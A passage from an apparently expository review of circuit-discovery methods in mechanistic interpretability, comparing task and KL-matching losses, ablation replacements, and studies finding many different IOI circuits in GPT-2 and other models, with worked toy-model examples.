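The last check used IOI prompts of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right pronoun refers to the first person. The researcher trained the masks only on prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. On those prompts, choosing the pronoun that matches the first name works as well as choosing the one that doesn't match the second. Prompts with two names of the same gender distinguish these rules, because the rule based on the second name always gives the wrong answer.

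The intact model evidently follows something close to the first rule. When only "him" and "her" are counted, it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits whose loss was below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, a large group of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. They followed the second rule, while other runs with the same settings produced circuits that generalised.

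The training prompts also contribute to this failure. Both rules give the same answers on every training prompt, so a loss that compares the circuit with the intact model on those prompts might not separate the rules either. More varied prompts would separate them. The result still shows that a circuit can reach a low loss on the training prompts while following a rule that the model doesn't follow, and that this can happen often.

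#### What went wrong, and how far it reaches

One explanation, from another interpretability researcher, is that in a graph with many nodes, the search can find ablations that would each do damage separately but whose effects cancel out to leave the right answer. A small circuit with a low loss may then depend on a particular combination of ablations. The final normalisation step may also help by amplifying a weak signal that the other nodes would normally drown out.

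The researcher acknowledges that the replication tests the pruning method and provides little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile. Sparse models might still have smaller circuits under a more faithful pruning method, but that would need to be tested. The replication also used different models and tasks from the original work, so it doesn't overturn Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit, which correctly predicted new mistakes in the intact model. The switch to zeros may have made the circuits less faithful than the original ones, as the researcher suspects. The 100 runs also shared one set of tuned hyperparameters, so they are not fully independent.

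It is also hard to say which nodes a faithful circuit should contain. The researcher ranked nodes by how much ablating each one raised the loss, then counted how many of the top 20 were in each circuit. Every circuit did badly. But many of the missing nodes had activations that were hard to interpret, and they may only keep the rest of the network in its normal operating range. A circuit that leaves them out might still describe the task correctly.

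### Two IOI circuits with almost no edges in common

If circuits that the model doesn't use can score well on a task loss, repeated searches should produce very different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for such circuits. They used Yu and colleagues' mask-training method, but put switches only on edges and replaced whatever the mask removed with zeros. The training loss scores only the answer to the task. GPT-2 ranks the right name above the wrong one on over 99% of IOI prompts, so it hardly matters here whether the loss scores the correct answer or the model's own.

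To push the search toward new circuits, they added a penalty for reusing edges. If $R$ is the set of edges in a circuit they have already found, the objective for the next one is

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{size}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rest}} + \frac{\lambda_3}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges, $l_e$ is the trainable number for edge $e$, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability that its switch is on. The first term rewards the right answer, the second charges for every edge, and the third penalises the circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The last term charges extra for edges in $R$.

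This produced two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each chose the right name over the wrong one on 100% of prompts. With either circuit removed, the rest of the model scored about 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the two circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in either one. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 of GPT-2's 32,491 edges, so the real overlap is about twice what chance predicts, though still very small.

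The same procedure gave pairs of circuits whose edges overlapped by 5% to 11% on the other benchmark tasks, including the Docstring task and several tests of grammatical agreement. Chen and colleagues found much more overlap between the nodes, so the circuits use many of the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently.

The search found different circuits even without the penalty on overlap. Chen and colleagues also ran the IOI search 20 times without it, changing only the random starting point. The circuits averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them, compared with 11 when the penalty was used.

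Counting only the edges that appear in all 20 circuits somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because an edge with an 80% chance of selection in each run has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20. But the runs did differ. Without the penalty, they selected 6,560 different edges in total, and each of these appeared in only about three runs on average.

#### A circuit with three edges

With only the 11 edges common to all the penalised runs, and every other edge set to zero, the model still got over 90% of IOI prompts right. Chen and colleagues then searched within those 11 for the smallest circuit that worked, and found one with three edges and 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value vectors of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and from that head directly to the output.

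Wang and colleagues had found that this head is one of those that lower the right name's score in the intact model, like component $c$ in the toy example. That suggests how three edges could be enough. Nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every token. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right name once, so a head that lowers the score of any name it attends to would lower the wrong name's score more, leaving the right name with the higher score. If this is what happens, the circuit gets the right answer from a head that normally makes that answer less likely. The head has also lost its attention pattern, as happened with the pronoun circuit in the replication.

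Chen and colleagues instead conclude from the three edges that even the smallest circuit has no indispensable part. When they removed one of the three from the otherwise intact model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This pattern is hard to interpret. The edges form a chain, so cutting one link should stop the signal as completely as cutting two. A score well below 50% also means the damaged model tends to favor the wrong name, which is different from having lost the information it needs.

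They also searched for circuits without the three edges. This failed on the full IOI dataset, with an average accuracy of 52.3%, but succeeded when they split the dataset by the order of the names and searched on each half separately. Chen and colleagues conclude that the three edges seem essential only because IOI combines two different tasks.

However, the split makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name in the prompt in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit could do well on either half by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name is repeated. The circuits that avoid the three edges may therefore be solving a different problem from the one that made IOI interesting.

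### Many mechanisms or a permissive loss

Chen and colleagues believe that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for IOI. They argue that the alternative circuits, unlike backup heads, are all active when the model runs normally, and that each discovered circuit is one of many valid ones. They don't see this as a reason to abandon circuit discovery, but they think researchers should stop describing any single circuit as the mechanism for a task.

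The other possibility is that the model does the task in one way and the loss is too easy to satisfy. A circuit only has to score one name above another with most of the network set to zero. Many sets of edges may do this even if the intact model never uses them separately. Nearly all of the paper's evidence comes from masked models, so it cannot rule this out.

Some of Chen and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the loss helps explain why the circuits differ. When they trained a different masking method with a KL divergence instead of a task loss, its circuits overlapped considerably more. But the loss isn't the whole explanation, because ACDC also used the KL divergence in their experiments and still gave different IOI circuits when they changed the order in which it examined the heads within a layer. With counterfactual activations in place of the removed edges, ACDC's circuits averaged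 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run.

#### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge $e$ adds a fixed vector $\mathbf{s}_e$ to the model's scores, so that a circuit's effect is approximately the sum of the vectors for its edges. If the circuit has $s$ edges out of $E$, there are $\binom{E}{s}$ possible circuits. Now round every score to the nearest multiple of $\delta$. If no entry of $\mathbf{s}_e$ is larger than $B$, the number of distinguishable results is at most

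$$K = \Big(\Big\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \Big\rceil + 1\Big)^{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of scores compared, which is the number of prompts times the number of scores per prompt. When there are more circuits than distinguishable results, at least two circuits must give nearly the same scores. If there are enough more, two of them must also have few edges in common. And if the model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin, small differences in the scores don't change the answer.

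The counting argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other. The theorem assumes that they also agree with the full model. It further assumes that edges have additive effects, which is doubtful when a mask removes over 95% of them. The argument also doesn't refer to what the model does when it runs normally. It counts sets of edges that give similar outputs, and we would expect to find many such sets if the loss were too permissive.

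The counting argument also suggests that the number of acceptable circuits depends on how much of the output the loss compares. There are about $10^{1900}$ ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2's 32,491 edges. Suppose each score can take only ten distinguishable values. If the loss compares one score per prompt, such as a logit difference, the argument guarantees matching circuits for datasets of up to about 1,900 prompts. If it compares all of the roughly 50,000 logits in GPT-2's vocabulary, the guarantee fails with a single prompt. Matching circuits might still exist, but counting alone doesn't show that they must.

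#### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with Chen and colleagues' paper, distinguishes three reasons circuits might differ. The discovery algorithm may be unstable, several subgraphs may reproduce the same behaviour, or the model may have several independent ways to do the task. The paper reports direct evidence for the first two. Its results are consistent with the third but don't establish it.

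The experiments used ACDC with a KL divergence and counterfactual activations, so they don't test mask training or a task loss directly. The researchers studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, mainly on the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. They varied how common the words were and extracted circuits three times for each condition. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions from the same condition, but the circuits worked about equally well on each other's test data.

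Much of the apparent disagreement between these circuits came from counting only the edges they all shared. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. Chen and colleagues' 20 runs might also look more alike if we counted the edges found in most runs.

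The researchers also checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms when they existed. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, one that copied from the prompt and one that used a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Edges specific to one rule's circuit did not help on the other rule. In the copying experiments, by contrast, edges specific to one word-frequency condition helped on the others almost as much as on their own.

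*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* says that researchers would have to ablate several circuits selectively to show that a model has several independent mechanisms. Chen and colleagues' completeness scores come close to such a test for their two IOI circuits. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, along with tens of thousands of others, and accuracy still falls to about chance. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism running alongside the first, the model should still have been able to use it. Either both circuits depend on some of the 96 edges they share, or the second works only when the mask has ablated the rest of the network.

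## Training a mask to reproduce the full model's outputs

With a matching loss, the target is whatever the intact model outputs, right or wrong. Researchers run the intact model on every training prompt and store its probabilities for the next token. They then train the switches so that the masked model gives the same probabilities. If $p$ is the intact model's distribution on a prompt and $q$ is the masked model's, the loss on that prompt is

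$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log p(y) \;-\; \sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$$

Only $q$ depends on the mask, so the first sum stays constant during training. The rest is a cross-entropy like the task loss, except that it weights each token by the intact model's probability instead of putting all the weight on the right answer. The KL divergence doesn't require labeling the prompts or choosing a wrong answer for comparison, which is one reason Conmy and colleagues recommend it.

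The loss can't fall below zero, and a mask with every switch on always reaches zero, so the size penalty is the only reason to turn a switch off. A task loss can favour removing a component even without a size penalty, as it did with component $c$ in the toy model.

### How the two losses push on the outputs

The gradients of the two losses show where they agree. Let $z_j$ be the masked model's logit for token $j$. Under the softmax, $\log q(y) = z_y - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its derivative with respect to $z_j$ is $\mathbf{1}[j=y] - q_j$, where $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ equals 1 if $j$ is the token $y$ and 0 otherwise. If $y^*$ is the correct answer, the gradients are

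$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\big[-\log q(y^*)\big] = q_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y^*], \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\big(q_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y]\big) = q_j - p_j$$

Training changes the logits only through the switches, and each switch's gradient is the sum of these terms, weighted by how strongly the switch affects each logit. Training pushes a logit up when its term is negative and down when its term is positive.

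Suppose the masked model currently gives "Mary", the right answer, a probability of 80%. The gradients on the logit for "Mary" depend on the intact model as follows:

| Intact model's probability of "Mary" | Task loss | Matching loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| 60% | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 10% | −0.20 | +0.70 |

When the intact model is confident and right, the two losses have nearly the same gradients. When it is right but unsure, giving "Mary" a probability of 60%, the task loss still pushes the masked model's probability towards 100%, while the matching loss pushes it towards 60%. The two losses differ most when the intact model is wrong.

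The two losses also differ in how they treat tokens unrelated to the task. If the intact model gives "the" a probability of 5% after an IOI prompt, a task loss over the whole vocabulary pushes that probability towards zero. A matching loss trains the masked model to match the 5%, so the mask has to keep the parts of the model that make "the" a plausible continuation.

For two possible answers, the relation between the losses is exact. If $d$ is the masked model's logit difference, right minus wrong, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the intact model's distribution (a constant), then

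$$-\log q(y^*) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p) - \big(1 - p(y^*)\big)\,d$$

The task loss is thus the matching loss plus a constant, minus the logit difference $d$ times the probability that the intact model gives to the wrong answer. The last term rewards a large $d$, with a weight of 0.01 if the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 99% and 0.9 if it gives it only 10%.

If training starts with every switch on, $q$ equals $p$ and the matching loss has a gradient of zero, so at first only the penalty closes switches. The task loss already has a gradient of $p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y^*]$, which pushes towards closing any switch whose part lowers the right answer's probability.

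A zero gradient also means that removing a part with a small effect adds very little to the KL divergence, particularly when the model is confident. In the toy model, removing $c$ from the intact model on the clean prompt raises $d$ from 2.5 to 3.5 but adds only 0.027 to the KL divergence. This may help explain why ACDC had trouble finding the negative heads in GPT-2 small, which make the right name less likely. With a threshold of 0.0575, Conmy and colleagues recovered nine heads, all from the manual IOI circuit, but none of the negative heads. To find those, they had to lower the threshold to about 0.004, which produced a circuit with 443 edges and many heads that Wang and colleagues had not described.

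### Leaving out the model's mistakes

Researchers can bring the two objectives closer by keeping only the prompts that the intact model gets right, which removes the cases where the losses disagree most. The losses still treat uncertainty and irrelevant tokens differently. For example, a model that gives "Mary" a probability of 55% counts as right, but a task loss will push that probability towards 100%.

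Filtering also changes what the circuit is supposed to explain. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of IOI prompts wrong, so dropping those prompts makes little difference to the average loss. But if a model fails on a third of the prompts, filtering removes that third from the dataset. Training then does not favor keeping parts that matter only when the model fails, whichever loss the researcher uses.

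Yu and colleagues use the intact model's most probable answer as the target, which trains the masked model to reproduce any mistakes the intact model makes. On a dataset filtered to prompts the model answers correctly, this is the same as the task loss. On an unfiltered dataset, the two differ only on the prompts the model gets wrong. The target also exaggerates the model's confidence. If the intact model gives a wrong name a probability of 55%, the loss keeps falling as the masked model's probability for that name rises towards 100%. This target would not restore component $c$ in the toy model either, because the toy model gets both prompts right.

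Some methods combine the two kinds of target. *EXP-CAM* (2025) masks image pixels instead of network parts to find a small region that gives the same classifier output as the full image. Its loss includes a cross-entropy on the classifier's original top label, which keeps the decision the same, and a KL divergence on the whole distribution, which discourages masks that preserve the label but distort the other probabilities.

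### From subnetwork probing to circuit discovery

Conmy and colleagues adapted Cao and colleagues' subnetwork probing so that they could compare it with ACDC. They removed the classification head and replaced the loss on labels, usually with a KL divergence. They also made a closing switch move a part's activation towards its value on a counterfactual prompt instead of towards zero. They prefer counterfactual activations because zeros can put the network in a state it would never normally reach. Cao and colleagues multiplied the weights by the switches, which can only shrink a part's output towards zero and can't turn it into the part's output on another prompt. Conmy and colleagues therefore put the switches on the activations. They first run the network on the counterfactual prompt $x'$ and store every activation. They then run it on the original prompt $x$, and each part passes on a blend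 of its current activation and the stored one.

For $N$ pairs of prompts, the matching term is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x_i)\,\|\,M_m(x_i, x_i')\big)$$

where $M(x_i)$ is the intact model's output distribution and $M_m(x_i, x_i')$ is the masked model's. The target comes from the original prompt alone. The counterfactual prompt affects only what the switched-off parts supply.

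When Conmy and colleagues ran these methods with each task's own metric instead of the KL divergence, some IOI circuits had logit differences above 15, far above the full model's.

### Matching the model at a chosen size

In their method, Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues also use the KL divergence and counterfactual activations, but they treat the size of the circuit as a constraint. If $G$ is the set of all edges and $C$ is the set of edges in the circuit, they look for

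$$\arg\min_{C}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_G(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y\mid x,\tilde{x})\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ \ge\ c$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the counterfactual prompt and $c$ is the smallest fraction of edges to remove. Gradient descent can't enforce this constraint directly, so they add a term to the loss:

$$\lambda_1 (t-s) + \lambda_2 (t-s)^2$$

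Here $s$ is the fraction of edges the mask removes and $t$ is the target. Training adjusts the switches to lower the total loss but adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it, so the penalty for falling short of the target keeps growing until the mask removes enough edges. In the GPT-2 experiments, Bhaskar and colleagues raised $t$ steadily from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. The fraction removed tended to settle a little below $t$, so they sometimes set $t$ above 1, even though $s$ cannot exceed 1.

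Choosing the size in advance makes circuits easier to compare, because a lower KL divergence at the same size means a closer match. With 200 IOI prompts and 96.6% of edges removed, which leaves about 1,100 edges, Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25 and ACDC reached 0.92. Bhaskar and colleagues give 0.69 as the value for choosing randomly between the two names. Since both methods used the KL divergence, the gap comes from how they search. ACDC tests edges one at a time, while Edge Pruning optimizes them all together.

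In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) applied a matching loss to longer outputs. They trained a small transformer to edit strings of symbols, for example by copying or reversing them, and then trained a mask over individual neuron activations for each of ten operations. Their loss is the cross-entropy between the intact model's stored output probabilities and the masked model's, plus a penalty on the switches. Minimising this cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence, because the two differ only by the entropy of the intact model's outputs, which doesn't depend on the mask.

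The equivalence holds only when the intact model's distribution comes first, as in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$. Mondorf and colleagues use the reverse, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, where the entropy term belongs to the masked model and changes during training. Dropping it would leave $-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)$, which is lowest when the masked model puts all its probability on the intact model's top answer, so the loss would no longer preserve the intact model's uncertainty.

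Their results with a matching loss depended heavily on the penalty weight. Raising the weight from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ shrank the circuit for copying from 29.8% of the activations to 2.2%, but its KL divergence rose from 0.001 to 4.18, so it no longer usefully matched the model.

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses the same basic objective, a KL divergence from the intact model plus a penalty on the average switch value, but uses it to train a mapping that predicts a large model's circuit from a small model's.

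### Whether matching preserves mistakes

A circuit that matched the full model perfectly would also reproduce all its mistakes. Mondorf and colleagues came close to this when they tested their method on small transformers compiled from programs, where they knew in advance which neurons carried out the computation. One compiled model, meant to repeat the last symbol of a string, was only 42% accurate, and the circuit they found reproduced its outputs with full faithfulness. This is a fairly easy test, because a compiled model contains little besides the program.

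The outputs of trained language models are harder to reproduce. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model. They tested Wang and colleagues' manual IOI circuit and circuits from three automated methods that all used a KL divergence from the intact model. Under mean ablation, the circuits agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

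Edge Pruning's circuits reproduced the fewest mistakes, at 11.4%. This rose to only 17.6% when Zhang and colleagues used counterfactual activations instead, as in Edge Pruning's own training. Yet the circuits' average logit difference was 1.002 times the model's, after adjusting for a baseline with no circuit. These circuits had only about 260 edges. A circuit with 6,498 edges, from a method that ranks edges by their gradients, reproduced 51.4% of the mistakes under counterfactual activations.

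This may happen because a matching loss averages over prompts, so failing to reproduce mistakes that the model makes on fewer than 1% of them adds little to the loss. The model may also prefer the wrong answer only slightly. If the model gives the wrong name a probability of 55% and the circuit gives the right name 55%, the circuit corrects the mistake and its loss on that prompt is only 0.02. When the penalty for keeping the parts behind a mistake is larger than the loss added by removing them, training removes them.

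Zhang and colleagues tested both explanations. To test rarity, they reran ACDC on IOI with half of the total weight on the model's mistakes. Agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. They also studied ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using the language model Gemma-2, which answered 38.4% of the discovery examples incorrectly. A circuit with 1% of the edges preserved 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its mistakes, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. To test the other explanation, they compared only prompts with similar margins between the top two answers. The gap between agreement on correct answers and on mistakes narrowed on several ARC tasks, but a gap remained for every IOI circuit.

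They also found that parts outside the manual IOI circuit produce many of the mistakes. They added 63 nodes to the circuit, each an attention head at a particular position in the prompt. On new prompts, this raised agreement on mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. They had chosen the nodes specifically to reproduce mistakes, whereas an ordinary matching loss does not target mistakes in particular.

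Some small circuits do reproduce the model's mistakes, though. Bhaskar and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on a much larger model, CodeLlama-13B, using the task of evaluating expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". With instructions but no worked examples, the model was right 82% of the time. The circuit kept 1,041 of almost 3.9 million edges, was right 79.25% of the time, and gave the same answer as the model on 90% of the expressions. If nearly all the answers were "True" or "False", the circuit repeated about 80% of the model's mistakes. The model makes mistakes much more often on this task than on IOI, so they affect the average loss more.

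### How much of the output to match

A researcher who uses a matching loss still has to decide which outputs should match. Let $A$ be a set of possible answers, such as the two names in an IOI prompt, and let $p(A)$ be the total probability that the intact model gives them. The KL divergence over the whole vocabulary splits exactly into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A)\,\|\,q(A)\big) + p(A)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{A}\,\|\,q_{A}\big) + \big(1-p(A)\big)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\bar A}\,\|\,q_{\bar A}\big)$$

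Here $p_A$ is the distribution over the answers alone and $p_{\bar A}$ is the distribution over all other tokens. The first part compares the total probability the two models give to the two names. The second compares how they divide that probability between the names, and the third compares how they divide the remaining probability among the other tokens.

Training the mask to match the model on just the answer tokens preserves only the comparison between the names. The circuit can then leave out whatever makes the model predict a name at all, along with anything that affects only the other tokens. This suits a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 chooses between "Mary" and "John". For a researcher studying how GPT-2 completes the sentence, predicting a name is part of the behaviour, and leaving it out makes the circuit look simpler than it is.

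The choice of which positions to compare also matters, because a language model makes a prediction after every token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* computes the KL divergence only at the last position. For a task based on repeated phrases in ordinary text, Conmy and colleagues measured it only where the model could predict the next word from an earlier occurrence of the phrase. Including every position would require the circuit to reproduce the model's predictions throughout the text.

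Rescaling the loss has less effect. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to find circuits, measures faithfulness as $1 - \mathrm{KL}/\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$, where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence with every edge removed, so a perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. The rescaling makes scores easier to compare across tasks, but it doesn't change which circuit matches best if the denominator is the same for every circuit.

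### Matching a single number

The narrowest target is the intact model's logit difference. When there are only two possible answers, the logit difference on a prompt determines both probabilities, so matching it exactly gives zero KL divergence between the masked and intact models' answer distributions. Problems arise when a search tries to approach this single number step by step.

Conmy and colleagues considered a version of ACDC that removes an edge unless doing so moves the circuit's score much further from the model's. They found it unstable, because a partly pruned model's logit difference can be above or below the intact model's 3.55, as in the run where it ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. The same edge can look useful or harmful depending on the logit difference when the search tests it.

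Suppose an edge adds 0.5 to the logit difference. If the partly pruned model is at 3.0, removing the edge takes it to 2.5, further from 3.55, so the search tends to keep the edge. If the model is at 5.0, removing the edge takes it to 4.5, closer to 3.55, so the search deletes the edge. If the edge instead lowers the logit difference by 0.5, the search deletes it at 3.0 and tends to keep it at 5.0. The resulting circuit therefore depends on the order in which the search examines the edges.

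Averages can also hide errors that cancel between prompts, as in the toy model. The intact model favours the right name by 2.5 on the clean prompt and by 0.5 on the counterfactual one, an average of 1.5. Keeping only $a$ and $c$ under zero ablation gives 1.5 on both prompts, so the averages match even though each prompt is off by 1.

The KL divergence avoids the averaging problem but only some of the instability. If a partly pruned model is too confident, removing a useful edge can lower the KL divergence too. This is less likely to happen by chance over the whole vocabulary and many prompts, because the removal has to bring most of the probabilities closer to the intact model's at once. Conmy and colleagues call the KL divergence the "least flawed" metric they tried, and it worked fairly well on every task except Docstring.

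### The toy model with a matching loss

With zero ablation and the same penalty of 0.01 per component, the toy model's eight masks have these KL divergences and totals:

| Components kept | KL, clean prompt | KL, counterfactual prompt | Total, clean prompt only | Total, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.425 | 0.030 | 0.425 | 0.227 |
| $a$ | 0.000 | 0.360 | **0.010** | 0.190 |
| $b$ | 0.121 | 0.273 | 0.131 | 0.207 |
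| $c$ | 0.969 | 0.273 | 0.979 | 0.631 |
| $a, b$ | 0.027 | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.086 |
| $a, c$ | 0.047 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.096 |
| $b, c$ | 0.425 | 0.709 | 0.445 | 0.587 |
| $a, b, c$ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.030 | **0.030** |

On the clean prompt, the best mask keeps only $a$. Its logit difference is 2.5, the same as the intact model's, so its KL divergence is zero. Both $b$ and $c$ are active in the intact model, but $b$ adds 1 and $c$ subtracts 1, so removing both leaves the output unchanged. A researcher with only this prompt would have a perfectly faithful circuit that is missing two of the three components.

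On the counterfactual prompt, $b$ and $c$ each add 1 to the logit difference, so they no longer cancel. With $a$ alone, the logit difference is −2.5 instead of −0.5, and the KL divergence is 0.360. When the KL divergence is averaged over both prompts, the best mask keeps all three components until the penalty reaches about 0.066 per component, where $c$ drops out. Above about 0.081, the best mask keeps nothing.

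Adding the counterfactual prompt shrinks the best circuit under the task loss from $\{a, b\}$ to $\{a\}$, but it expands the best circuit under the matching loss from $\{a\}$ to $\{a, b, c\}$, because the masked model now has to reproduce two different results.

Adding more prompts like the clean one would not have helped, because $b$ and $c$ would cancel on each of them and $\{a\}$ would remain the best mask. The dataset needs prompts on which the candidate circuits give different outputs, but a researcher who doesn't yet know what $b$ and $c$ do may find it hard to think of such prompts.

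## What the masked-out parts receive

So far, the toy model has used zero ablation, so a switched-off component adds nothing to the logit difference. With other replacements, training on the same two losses produces different circuits, because a switch affects the output only through the difference between a component's real activation and its replacement.

The blending formula shows why. If part $k$ passes on $h_k = m_k y_k + (1-m_k)\tilde y_k$, the gradient of the loss $D$ for its switch is

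$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial m_k} = \frac{\partial D}{\partial h_k}\cdot\big(y_k-\tilde y_k\big)$$

When $y_k$ and $\tilde y_k$ are equal, this is zero. Only the size penalty then acts on the switch, and it closes however much the network relies on the part. For the toy model's three components on the clean prompt, $y_k-\tilde y_k$ is:

| Replacement | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.5 | 1 | −1 |
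| Mean over both prompts | 2.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 0 | −2 |

### What each replacement keeps

While GPT-2 processes the sentence about Mary and John at the store, its activations carry several kinds of information. They indicate that a name is likely to come next, that the sentence is about a store, and that "John" has occurred twice. The replacements treat these differently:

| Replacement | A name comes next | The sentence is about a store | Which name occurs twice |
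|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | removed | removed | removed |
| Mean over many IOI prompts | kept | mostly removed | removed |
| Counterfactual (same sentence, other names) | kept | kept | changed |

Zero ablation also removes constant offsets. A part may output nearly the same vector on every prompt, and the parts downstream were trained with that vector present. They process a vector of zeros as an ordinary input, not as a sign that information is missing, and it is often unlike the inputs they received in training. Miller and colleagues repeat an earlier objection that the zero point is arbitrary.

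A mean keeps whatever the reference prompts have in common, so the choice of prompts matters. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". All of these call for a name, so the mean still contains the information that a name comes next. Gao and colleagues averaged over pretraining data, which preserves only what is common to code in general. Their circuit for closing strings therefore has to compute anything specific to strings itself.

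A mean can also be a vector that no prompt would produce. If a head outputs a different vector for each name, the average over a hundred names may not resemble any of those vectors. Conmy and colleagues therefore object to means as well as zeros.

A counterfactual activation comes from a real prompt. It keeps everything the two prompts share and changes only what differs between them. For Greater-Than, the usual counterfactual changes the starting year to one ending in "01", so almost any two-digit number is a valid continuation. The correct continuation of both prompts is a two-digit number, so the circuit can leave out the parts that make the model predict one.

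The counterfactual prompt can be neutral or favour another answer. An IOI prompt with three different names favours neither original name. A prompt with the two names swapped supplies evidence for the wrong one, as component $a$ does in the toy model when its switch is off. The circuit then has to overcome that evidence to produce the right answer.

### How the replacement helps define the task

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts has no single best circuit until someone specifies the ablation. Researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zero ablation. Those who want to know how the model picks the right name, given that it will output one, should use mean ablation.

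Miller and colleagues tested this argument on Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which was reported to recover 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges between heads, but they tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads outside the circuit with means. This left every connection between the remaining heads working, including those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the edges outside the circuit instead, the circuit recovered close to 150% of the model's logit difference on average, so by that measure it favours the right name much more strongly than the model does.

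The percentages behind this average also vary widely between prompts. Few were close to 100%, and some exceeded 10,000%. Percentages that large can occur when the full model gives the right name only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one, because the circuit's logit difference is then divided by a number close to zero. Wang and colleagues' ratio of two averages avoids this problem.

Even the number of prompts used to compute the mean affected the score. The circuit appeared to recover more of the logit difference as Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts, and they reproduced the 87% with only about four. They suggest that a mean over so few prompts still carries traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers, and that using more prompts averages these traces out.

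Miller and colleagues also examine a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, a larger language model, for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. The researchers who found the circuit had tested it by replacing activations outside it with their means. When Miller and colleagues used activations from other prompts instead, its accuracy fell to zero. They explain that a mean removes the information about the sport, which reduces accuracy to chance, or 33%. Activations from a prompt about another athlete point to that athlete's sport, so the model is wrong every time. They don't take this as a refutation, because the original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the whole circuit.

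### The toy model with counterfactual activations

Under counterfactual ablation in the toy model, $a$ supplies −2.5 when its switch is off, and $b$ and $c$ each supply +1 when theirs are off. With every switch off, the logit difference $d$ is −0.5, which is the model's output on the counterfactual prompt. The switch on $b$ has no effect, because $b$ supplies +1 either way.

If only $a$ stays on, $d$ is $2.5 + 1 + 1 = 4.5$. This gives "Mary" a probability of about 99%, so this mask has the lowest task loss. But the intact model's $d$ is 2.5, so the KL divergence is 0.084. Switching $c$ on as well changes its contribution from +1 to −1 and brings $d$ to exactly 2.5. With the penalty of 0.01 per component, the matching total is 0.020 for $\{a, c\}$ and 0.094 for $\{a\}$.

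The best masks on the clean prompt for each combination of loss and replacement are:

| Replacement | Task loss | Matching loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\{a, b\}$, $d = 3.5$, total 0.050 | $\{a\}$, $d = 2.5$, total 0.010 |
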